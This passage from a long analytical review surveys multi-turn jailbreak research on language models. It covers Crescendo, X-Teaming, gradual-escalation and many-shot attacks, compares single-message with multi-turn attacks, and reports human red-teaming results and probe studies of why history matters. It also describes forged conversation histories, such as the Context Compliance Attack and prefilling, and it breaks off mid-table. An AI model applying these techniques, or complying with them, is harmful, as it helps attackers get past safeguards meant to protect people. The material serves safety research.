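The results in this table can't be compared directly with those in the previous one, so they don't show that OpenAI cut X-Teaming's success rate from 32.7% on GPT-5 to 13.8% on GPT-5.6 Luna, or that DeepSeek cut it from 73.0% to 23.9%. The two studies share an attacking model, GPT-4o as judge and two researchers, but their five-point judging instructions came from different sources, and their attacks were configured for different purposes. Wei and colleagues also count only a score of 5 as a success.

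Studies differ on that last choice. *SoK*, which also uses GPT-4o and a five-point scale, counts a 4 as a success too. A reply that contains clearly prohibited content but misses part of the request could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

Qwen 3 30B-A3B, the only model that seems to appear in both tables, allows a rough comparison of the two set-ups. X-Teaming succeeded on 62.4% of requests against it in the first study and 67.9% in the second. These rates are close enough to suggest that the different set-ups don't fully explain a drop of 50 points, as for DeepSeek. The smaller drop from Gemini 3 Flash (53.5%) to Gemini 3.8 Flash (46.5%) could easily come from the set-up or from chance.

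Even a genuine drop might not extend to other attacks. X-Teaming appeared in 2025, and developers have since had time to find its weaknesses and train against it. A newer model may resist it and still fail against an attack its developer hasn't encountered. The five-turn limit also lowers the measured rates. When Wei and colleagues continued the failed X-Teaming conversations for up to five more turns, the success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 13.8% to 22.0%. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's 2026 models.

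### Several turns against a single message

None of these figures shows whether spreading an attack over several turns makes it more effective than a single well-written prompt. Published comparisons give sharply conflicting results, largely because they compare different things.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) describes an experiment that tested the same attacks as single messages and as conversations. The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, but the effect of the format varied widely between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message, and a third of the attacks worked only as a single message. These models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because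 it changes little apart from the format.

Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, have reported much larger gaps. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with downloadable weights. Each model received 1,024 separate prompts, then multi-turn attacks in which another model played the attacker. The average success rate was 13.1% for single prompts and 64.2% for conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) made the same comparison for 15 closed models, using about 2,000 single prompts per model and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows some results from both studies, in per cent.

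| Target model | Weights | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Open | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Open | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.33 | 25.86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 23.98 | 43.47 |
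| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova Micro | Closed | 64.91 | 30.85 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.05 | 7.89 |

Chang and colleagues describe the increase for the open models as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from about 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. The increase is still very large for most of the models.

However, the attacker in the multi-turn tests could read a refusal and try something else, while each single prompt got only one chance. The gap therefore reflects feedback and extra attempts as well as the conversation's history. If each attempt had an independent 13.1% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but extra attempts can produce a large gap even if the earlier messages have no influence.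 The matched experiment from 2024 avoids this problem, but it also leaves out the adaptation that makes a conversation useful to a real attacker.

Amazon's Nova models don't fit this pattern. Single-message attacks succeeded more often than multi-turn attacks against all three versions in the study, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Cisco's team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, so the single-message test may have included prompts that work especially well on Nova. A developer can't use either test as a substitute for the other. GPT-5.4, for example, looks nearly as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 to single messages, but multi-turn attacks succeed against it more than twice as often.

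Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. In reasoning mode, the model works through a problem before it answers. Both figures come from the same test, so the difference is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts. Customers who choose the faster mode to save time or money may not know that it is much more vulnerable.

In Cisco's tests, success depended more on which model was attacked than on the type of multi-turn attack. Across the 15 closed models, average success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. For each type of attack, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was about 80 percentage points or more.

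Both reports rely on the company's own tools and labels, and Chang and colleagues warn that their model judge produces false positives and false negatives. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Conley and Chang count attacks, averaging several per conversation, while Zhang and colleagues count forbidden requests. The broad ranking of models still agrees with *MT-JailBench*, where Gemini 3 Pro was also far more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This agreement between two teams that used different prompts, budgets and judges is better evidence about these models than either set of percentages alone.

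### Human attackers

All of these attacks were automated. In the best-known test with human attackers, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers through the data company Scale AI. The red-teamers used an ordinary chat window, couldn't see inside the model or edit its earlier replies, and each had 30 minutes per request. They targeted four versions of a small Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against attacks.

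For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one person first tried to jailbreak the model. If that person got only a partial answer, a second person started over, and if a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a third could try. GPT-4o was used for a final check. Six automated attacks were also run on each request, and the automated side counted as successful if any of them worked.

People still succeeded more often than the automated attacks, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defences where the team ran both. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried, although the two tests differed in other ways. A successful human attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

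More than nine in ten of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn. But nobody asked the same people to try with a single message, so the study can't separate the benefit of a conversation from the benefit of a skilled and persistent person. The automated attacks in the comparison weren't built for long conversations, and the code for Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, wasn't yet available. The result is therefore strong evidence that a low success rate for automated single-message attacks gave developers very little information about human attackers, but weaker evidence that people outperform the automated multi-turn attacks that came later.

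Attackers' knowledge of the subject mattered too. In a separate test, the red-teamers tried to recover specialised biology knowledge that the researchers had tried to remove from a model. They again succeeded more often than the automated attacks, by 25.6 points over all six combined. But their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench tests, even without the 30-minute limit. Li and colleagues at Scale AI suspect that people without training in biology struggle to design such attacks. Automated studies don't capture this difficulty well, because the attacking model has its own knowledge of the subject.

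### Developers' own results

AI companies also test their models over several turns before release, and some report the results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model's multi-turn behaviour was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, some replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline replies than its predecessor in a new set of multi-turn tests on election integrity. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results comparable to those of Sonnet 4.6, although the newer model tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation.

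OpenAI claims a larger improvement. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", based on OpenAI's own offline tests and jailbreak testing by internal and external teams. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't present that set as specifically multi-turn, so the figures are evidence of better resistance to jailbreaks in general. The remaining 8.5% is also not an attack success rate in the sense used by Zhang and colleagues, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker.

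Most of these statements compare a model with its predecessor on tests that the developer designed. They indicate the direction of change, but readers can't derive a success rate for Crescendo or X-Teaming from them. Comparisons between generations can also be hard to interpret. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists appropriate replies in 94% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders, so at least some of the 30-point gain may reflect a change in marking. The test also measures how well a model supports someone at risk rather than how well it resists an attacker.

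Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system instructions include safety guidance, than through the API without them, both in single messages and in conversations. Conley and Chang deliberately tested models without the system instructions and filters that a finished product would have. Their success rates may therefore be too high for a well-protected chatbot, but they are still relevant to a business that connects a model to its own software and adds little protection.

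### Use outside the laboratory

Real attackers do jailbreak models, which is why MITRE rates its general jailbreak entry as Realized. But the entry covers every kind of jailbreak, so the rating doesn't show that any particular incident involved a long conversation.

Conley and Chang claim that real adversaries reword refused requests, split up tasks and escalate gradually. This is plausible, since these tactics require only a chat window and some patience. But their data come from prompts their team selected, and they caution against treating the results as estimates of how often such attacks happen. The success rates above don't estimate this either. Doing so would require knowing how many users try these attacks, and only the companies that run the models have the conversation records for that.

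Alongside refusals and automatic classifiers, OpenAI describes detecting and disrupting misuse after the fact, applying tighter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, and improving its safeguards' ability to take several conversations into account. The last of these suggests that OpenAI expects some attackers to spread a request over several messages, since it would otherwise have little reason to connect separate conversations. These precautions don't show how many of its users have carried out such attacks or what harm followed.

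## Why earlier messages change later answers

A model generates each reply from the whole thread, so earlier messages are bound to affect its answers. It is harder to explain why some earlier messages lead a model to break a rule it follows when the same request is sent on its own.

Researchers and AI companies have proposed several causes. Models tend to keep their replies consistent with the text before them, system instructions may lose influence as a conversation grows, and developers have used mostly short exchanges to train models to refuse. Another possibility is that earlier messages have little effect, and attackers succeed more often because sending ten messages gives them ten chances. Experiments have tested some of these ideas, mostly on small or older models.

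### Consistency with earlier text

A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and most texts carry on as they began. After three helpful replies about the plot of a film, a fourth helpful reply is a much more likely continuation than a sudden refusal. Crescendo's developers explained their attack in roughly this way, and the Echo Chamber team called the tendency "consistency bias", but neither group tested its effect separately from other possible causes.

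A model might give extra weight to text labeled "assistant", which marks it as the model's own, or the content of the earlier messages might have the same effect whoever wrote it. In the film example, the bot describes the murder partly because $H_3$ already includes the porter, his sister and the crossed line. If the effect depends on the label, the attack should weaken when the same words appear in a user's message.

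In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested this on two versions of Llama 3 8B. One had Meta's ordinary safety training. The other also had circuit breakers, further training that disrupts the model's internal calculations when it starts to produce harmful text. The team carried out five successful Crescendo conversations by hand, fed altered versions of them to both models, and examined how the models' internal calculations changed.

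A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and revises that list layer by layer. The list depends on the text that came before, so the same word can have different representations in different conversations. The researchers took 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful examples, each a single prompt with its reply. They used most of this data to train small classifiers, called probes, to tell from one token's 4,096 numbers whether it came from a harmless or harmful reply. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on the rest.

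The team then kept the final reply of each Crescendo conversation fixed and varied how many turns the model received. Let $k$ be the number of turns in the input, counting the last one, and $v_{i,k}$ the representation of the reply's $i$-th token. For a reply of $m$ tokens, the share that the probe labels harmful is

$$h(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(v_{i,k}),$$

where $P$ equals 1 if the probe labels the token harmful and 0 if not. The reply has the same words for every $k$, so any change in $h(k)$ comes from the history.

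As the researchers added turns, $h(k)$ tended to fall. The steepest drop usually came between one turn and two, although one of the five conversations didn't follow this pattern. With the full conversation in the input, the forbidden reply looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones, but it looked much more harmful when the team replaced the history with a direct request for the forbidden content. Similarly, the film bot's account of the murder might look like rule-breaking after "Reveal the ending" and like ordinary film talk after a chat about the hotel staff.

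Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each Crescendo message lacks an explicit sign of harm, so the model's representations stay in a "benign" region and the model does not refuse. This fits the earlier finding that Crescendo's success on Llama 2 fell below 1% when the attacker named the sensitive subject outright.

To test the effect of the labels, the researchers put the whole history into one user message. The probe results were nearly identical, and the models generally still produced the forbidden content. The researchers also blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies, leaving only the user's messages. In some conversations the harmful share rose, so the model's own replies had helped make the ending look harmless. In others it hardly changed, and they suspect that the user's messages mattered more there.

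So the "assistant" label seems to have very little effect, at least in these models. The results are still compatible with the broader idea that text on a subject makes more of the same likely. Letting the model write the replies also has a practical advantage for attackers, who would otherwise need to have the sensitive material already.

This small study tested one attack on two closely related models and included only conversations in which the attack succeeded. The researchers trained the probes on single exchanges and acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation. They also observed the models' representations without altering them. The study therefore shows that a forbidden reply looks more harmless in the model's internal representations after a Crescendo history, but not that this change makes the model comply.

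If models continue as they began, an early refusal should also make later refusals more likely. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *MultiBreak*, a collection of 10,389 scripted multi-turn jailbreaks that cover 2,665 distinct forbidden requests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused a message, it gave a structured explanation, and the conversation stayed safe in later turns. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen 3 rarely refused and continued with the subject even after a warning, which may have left them more exposed. These observations of how each model tends to reply are only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways.

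### System instructions in a long thread

System instructions usually stand at the start of the input, and every new turn puts more text between them and the reply. *SoK* lists "instruction drift" and a bias towards recent text among the weaknesses that escalating attacks exploit, but its experiments don't test either.

Long conversations could plausibly weaken system instructions by shrinking their share of the input, but a model doesn't weigh text by its length. Instructions of 300 words make up three quarters of the input when the user's first message is 100 words, and less than 3% after another 10,000 words of conversation. For each new token, however, the model calculates how much every earlier token should count, and one short instruction can count for more than pages of chat.

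The fading influence of system instructions can't explain many of the successful attacks. Cisco's researchers tested models without the system instructions that a finished product would have, and multi-turn attacks still succeeded far more often than single messages on most of them. Crescendo conversations can also be very short, and one that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied had only four turns. System instructions may well lose influence over several hundred messages, but a model that complies on the fourth turn is probably failing for another reason.

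This cause should matter most for rules that exist only in the system instructions. The film bot may have learned to refuse malware requests in any conversation, but its developer never trained it to keep this film's ending secret. For that rule, the bot depends on one paragraph at the top of the thread.

### Safety training on short exchanges

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

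A person in distress doesn't plan a series of escalating requests, so this example suggests that safeguards can weaken without a deliberate attack. OpenAI's admission is useful because the company can study far more real conversations than outside researchers can. But the pattern could have several causes. The model might have had too little safety training on long conversations, or it might be following the tone of earlier messages.

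According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it concerns users in distress rather than people who deliberately steer the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time.

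Circuit breakers provide more direct evidence about training. Their developers trained the model on examples with a single prompt and reply, which cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo 20 times on each of ten forbidden requests. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the model with circuit breakers. The extra training protected the model much less in conversations than in the single-message exchanges it covered.

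Results for individual requests varied a good deal around the average. Circuit breakers reduced Crescendo's success from 55.6% to 7.1% on one request. On another, success rose from 52.9% to 62.5%, though with so few attempts the rise could easily be chance. The two averages also come from different teams that used different tests. Crescendo could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times after refusals, so part of the 54.2% may be due to repeated tries rather than to the conversation.

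A gap in training and a tendency towards consistency can both make earlier messages change later answers. A model could learn from predicting text to continue in the same vein, and safety training on single messages would do little to correct that habit.

### Length against order

If long conversations weaken safeguards simply by being long, the content of the earlier turns shouldn't matter much. The *SoK* team tested this with 100 forbidden requests. They sent each one directly, then tried repeating it up to ten times with small changes of wording after each refusal, and finally used Foot-in-the-Door to approach it gradually over a maximum of ten turns. These are the success rates, in per cent:

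| Target model | One direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repeating the request added 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalation added 39 to 62. A longer thread isn't enough by itself to produce the success rates in the last column.

However, the repeated requests and the escalating ones differ in the history they create as well as in their order. An attacker who repeats a refused request in the same thread fills the history with refusals. Foot-in-the-Door deletes refused messages and asks the model to improve evasive answers, so its history consists mostly of compliance. If models tend to act consistently with their earlier answers, the refusals would have made the repeated requests less likely to succeed. Making the direct request after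 ten turns of harmless chat about something else would be a cleaner test of the effect of conversation length.

The team's other experiment keeps the number of turns the same and changes only the questions that come before the forbidden one. It uses MRCJ, an attack that draws on a bank of questions with a label for how malicious each one is. In one version the questions grew steadily more malicious, in another they all stayed mild, and in a third they came from the full range in random order. The final requests were 50 forbidden questions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

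| Target model | Rising | All mild | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |

On Llama 3, escalation succeeded on 41 of the 50 questions, compared with 23 for mild questions and 24 for a random order. The advantage disappears on three weaker models, since order has little room to help when a model complies with almost any request. Mild questions matched escalation on both Vicuna models, and a random order matched it on Mistral. *SoK* presents escalation as the strongest order on every model, but on these three it only ties for first place.

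The Vicuna results also show how much a bad question order can reduce the attack's success. An openly malicious question near the start may cause a refusal that stays in the conversation history, though the experiment doesn't check this. In a related test, the team tried seven ways of spreading the same overall escalation over four steps, all ending at the same level. On Llama 3, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96%. No single pace worked best on every model.

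Together, these experiments are good evidence that the content and order of earlier messages matter, at least for models with reasonably strong safety training. But most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Some newer models resist multi-turn attacks much better, and order may have a larger or smaller effect on them.

### History against recent messages

A well-ordered conversation can still contain more messages than the attack needs. Wei and colleagues measured this by removing the attacker's earliest messages from finished attacks and sending the rest, word for word, in a new thread, where the target model wrote new replies. If the judge gave the shorter version the same score, the later messages could evidently work without the removed ones.

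Let $v_j$ be the score that the original attack reached at turn $j$, and $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ the score after a replay of only the last $k$ messages up to that turn. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score:

$$E_j = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that the researchers accept. Dividing $E_j$ by $j$ gives the share of the attacker's messages that the replay needed.

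Suppose an attack reaches the top score of 5 on its fifth turn. The researchers send the fifth message alone in a new thread, and the reply scores 2. When they send the fourth and fifth messages in another new thread, the attack reaches 3. With the third, fourth and fifth, it reaches 5 again, so the first two messages weren't needed. The effective horizon is three messages out of five turns, a ratio of $3/5$, or 0.6.

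Whether a later message works without the earlier ones depends partly on how it refers to them. In a new thread, a model can't tell what "Tell me more about that" refers to, but it can answer "Describe the porter's last scene at the hotel" because the request includes enough context.

Wei and colleagues replayed successful X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B and successful TROJail attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. TROJail trains a model by trial and error to write the attacker's messages. For attacks of three to five turns, the average ratio of messages needed to messages sent was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger run with 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it was 0.51, or about two and a half messages out of five. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. Each two-turn attack has a ratio of either 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in 54% of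 the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks.

Much of an attack's effect on the model therefore comes from its most recent messages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards weaken a little with every turn. The effect of recent messages also fits the pattern inside the Llama models, where a single earlier turn usually made the largest difference to how harmful a reply looked.

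The attacker may still have needed the early turns to find the later messages, so the replay doesn't show that those turns were useless. The user in the film example asks about the porter's devotion because the bot has just told her that he would do anything for his sister. Once she knows this, she can put it into her next message and start a new thread without the earlier turns, but she learned it from those turns.

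A training experiment in the same paper supports this reading. When an attack succeeds, TROJail gives every message in it the same credit for the outcome. When Wei and colleagues instead gave no credit to messages before the effective horizon, the trained attacker did better in five of nine tests and worse in the other four. When they gave those messages a small part of the credit, results improved in all nine. The attacker apparently learned something from the early messages, though less than from the later ones.

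An attacker who already has a good script can sometimes succeed without adapting it to the target's replies. The messages in MultiBreak's scripts are fixed in advance. Song and colleagues produced 880 new scripts using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as a practice target, then tried them on GPT-5. The scripts succeeded 32.4% of the time according to one judge and 54.9% according to another.

The replay measure can underestimate the horizon because models draw their replies at random, so a short sequence can succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues accept that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. The horizon is undefined if even the full sequence fails when replayed. The main results also come from two older Llama models.

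In a different test on newer models, the same researchers took failed attacks, returned to the highest-scoring turn and let the attacker continue from there. X-Teaming's final success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna was 25.1% when the thread kept all the attacker's messages up to that turn, and 33.9% when it kept only those the replay had needed. Both attacks succeeded more often with the shorter history on all six target models, so extra history can evidently hinder an attacker. However, finding the shorter history required extra replays, and each replay gave the target another chance to write a more useful reply, which may account for some of the improvement.

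### Conversation against retries

Most multi-turn attacks involve many attempts as well as a long history. Zhang and colleagues warn that one attack may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

This is how a 10% chance per attempt grows to 65% over ten.

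Published comparisons often ignore the effect of extra attempts. *M2S* (2025), which presents a way to rewrite multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, contrasts success rates above 70% for human multi-turn attacks with single-digit rates for automated single messages. It also describes the human attacks as slow and expensive, and that effort must explain some of the gap.

Song and colleagues measured the effect of retries by sending each script up to ten times and counting it as a success if any attempt worked. They used scripts from MultiBreak and four older collections, including MHJ, a set of jailbreaks by Scale AI's human red-teamers. The table shows the results on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with Llama Guard as the judge. The last column applies the formula above to the rate for one try.

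| Collection | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 10 tries, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.3 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 47.8 |
| RedQueen | 7.0 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 51.6 |
| SafeDialBench | 11.8 | 26.7 | 35.3 | 71.5 |
| MHJ | 48.8 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 99.9 |
| MultiBreak | 68.2 | 91.3 | 93.8 | over 99.9 |

RedQueen's success rate rose almost fivefold between one try and ten, although the attacker's messages stayed the same. But all the actual rates are below the formula's predictions, probably because the scripts vary in quality. If 10 scripts out of 100 always work and the other 90 never do, the success rate is 10% after both one try and ten. The 65% figure applies only if every script has a 10% chance on each try.

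MultiBreak also compares its scripts with single-message attacks. Song and colleagues used ADV-LLM, a model that writes adversarial prompts, to produce single messages for the same forbidden requests. With one try each, the scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns rose from two to six. In one category of request, six-turn scripts had a success rate 44.8 percentage points higher than single messages.

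This comparison favours the scripts. Song and colleagues built the collection from scripts that had succeeded in at least 75% of their trials across several practice models and judges, but they don't describe a similar selection for the single messages. The 44.8-point gap also comes from the five categories where single messages did worst, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

A smaller test avoids some of these problems. Song and colleagues took 50 requests from outside their collection and had their trained models turn them into conversations. The table shows the success rates for one try, in per cent.

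| Target model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |

Conversations of two to six turns still did better, but only by 3 to 13 points, and longer ones brought no consistent further gain. The conversation may not explain all of this difference, because a model that Song and colleagues had trained to write jailbreaks reworked the requests for the multi-turn versions but not for the single messages.

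Each single message was also tried only once. On Llama 3.1 8B, if each try had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of five tries would succeed 34% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a conversation of two to six turns. The real figure would probably be lower than 34%, for the same reason that the scripts fell short of the formula, but retries could easily close a gap of this size.

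The repeated requests in the *SoK* experiment don't show whether gradual escalation succeeds because of the conversation history or because it gives the attacker more tries. Ten more tries in the same thread raised success on GPT-4o only from 12% to 18%, whereas ten independent tries at 12% would have reached 72%, about the same as gradual escalation. But each refusal became part of the history for the next try, which an attacker can avoid by opening a new thread each time. A fair test would give two attackers the same number of messages and let both learn from every reply, with one continuing a single thread and the other starting a new one each time. Any difference in success would be due to the history in the model's input.

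## Forged messages in the conversation history

Many services accept whatever conversation history the calling software sends, so an attacker can write the model's replies as well as the user's messages. The attacker can then make it look as if the model has already complied, without first having to persuade it to.

### Who keeps the history

Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default. The server doesn't keep the conversation between requests, so the developer's software sends the whole thread every time. The guide also says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write them. A developer might do this for ordinary reasons, such as demonstrating a format with two sample replies or continuing a chat that began with a different model.

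OpenAI lets developers either send the full list of user and assistant messages with each request, or have OpenAI store the conversation under an identifier and send only the new message. Anthropic is testing a similar storage feature, which keeps a thread until five minutes after its last request. But an attacker with an API key can ignore these storage features and send a complete history.

Chat applications such as ChatGPT keep the thread on the provider's servers, and the user can only add user messages. Products that other businesses build on an API may also keep the thread on a server, or they may keep it in the user's browser. If the cinema chain's web page keeps the conversation in the browser and the chain's server forwards whatever the browser sends, a visitor with some technical skill could rewrite the film bot's earlier replies. She couldn't if the chain's server kept the thread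 and accepted only her newest message.

A related technique is prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's next reply and the model continues from there. Anthropic's API now returns an error if a developer tries this with any model newer than the Claude 4.5 generation. The restriction applies only to an assistant message at the end of the thread, so developers can still write earlier ones.

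A model can't be sure it wrote a message just because the message is labeled "assistant", and it has no separate record to check. It can still look for clues, such as a phrase it would be unlikely to choose. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models with assistant training recognize and react to their own text, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether eight models could detect inserted text. However, in both studies the researchers told the models what to look for. In one, they warned the model that researchers had written the start of its response in half of all cases, and in the other, they asked whether anyone had tampered with the conversation. An ordinary request contains no such warning, so a model that can spot a forgery when asked may still go along with one.

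### A false exchange in which the model has agreed

The simplest forgery is a single false reply. Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem, who helped develop Crescendo, call this the Context Compliance Attack in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025).

In the film example, a user asks about the murder and then writes the bot's answer herself. In this forged answer, the bot talks a little about the crime, says it is willing to go further and asks whether she would like to know the killer's name. She adds "yes" and sends the whole thread. The bot receives a conversation in which it appears to have made an offer that the user accepted. It has only one chance to refuse, whereas in a Crescendo attack it could refuse at any of several turns.

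Russinovich and Salem chose 11 tasks, from writing a profane rant to giving instructions for making weapons and drugs. They made up to five attempts at each task on each model, counted one success as enough, and checked the outputs by hand. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a blog post about the same work, lists results for ten of the tasks on 20 models:

| Target models | Tasks completed, out of 10 |
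|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and 34B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2 Flash | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| o1, Phi-4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 0 |

The attack succeeded in 162 of the 200 combinations of model and task (81%), counting one Phi-4 result that Microsoft puts in brackets without explanation. Most successes came on the first attempt. An explicit sex scene was the hardest to obtain, and some models needed up to five attempts.

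These results show that the forgery worked on most leading models of early 2025, but not how much it increased compliance, because Russinovich and Salem don't report how often the models would have complied with the same requests sent directly. Some of the tasks were mild, such as a story in which one man cuts another in a fight, and a model might well have written that without a forged history. The researchers also say that a model was often more likely to discuss related subjects after the attack had succeeded once, but they give no figures. They don't explain why the attack always failed on the two Llama 2 models, the oldest in the test.

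The attacker must control the conversation history, either through an API that accepts a history from the user or by running a copy of the model on their computer. Microsoft says that Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers. For APIs that do accept a history, it proposes that providers store the history themselves or sign it cryptographically. The attacker doesn't need much skill, since Microsoft has added the attack to its free testing toolkit, and *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a project to generate safety tests, had GPT-4o and Mixtral write the false exchanges.

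### Hundreds of invented examples

An attacker can also fill the history with examples. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long run of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then adds the real question at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), studied prompts with up to several hundred pairs, called "shots". Models had only recently gained context windows large enough for prompts of that length.

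The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains 50 English sentences with French translations and then one more English sentence, the model will probably translate it. Similarly, if a prompt contains hundreds of forbidden questions with helpful answers and then one more forbidden question, the obvious continuation is another helpful answer.

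On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. In a yes-or-no test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers. Llama 2 70B followed the same trend, but its small context window limited the number of examples. On requests for violent, deceptive or otherwise harmful content, the share of harmful replies from Claude 2.0 was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

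Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many questions. The minus sign makes the left side positive. A lower value means the reply is more likely, and 0 means it is certain. The curve starts at $C + K$ when $n$ is 1, and the exponent $\alpha$ controls how quickly it falls towards $K$ as the attacker adds examples. When $K$ is 0, the curve is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ on a graph with logarithmic scales.

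With made-up values of $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, every fourfold increase in examples halves the left side. If all the questions are equally hard, the probability of a one-word harmful answer rises like this:

| Examples ($n$) | Left side of the equation | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
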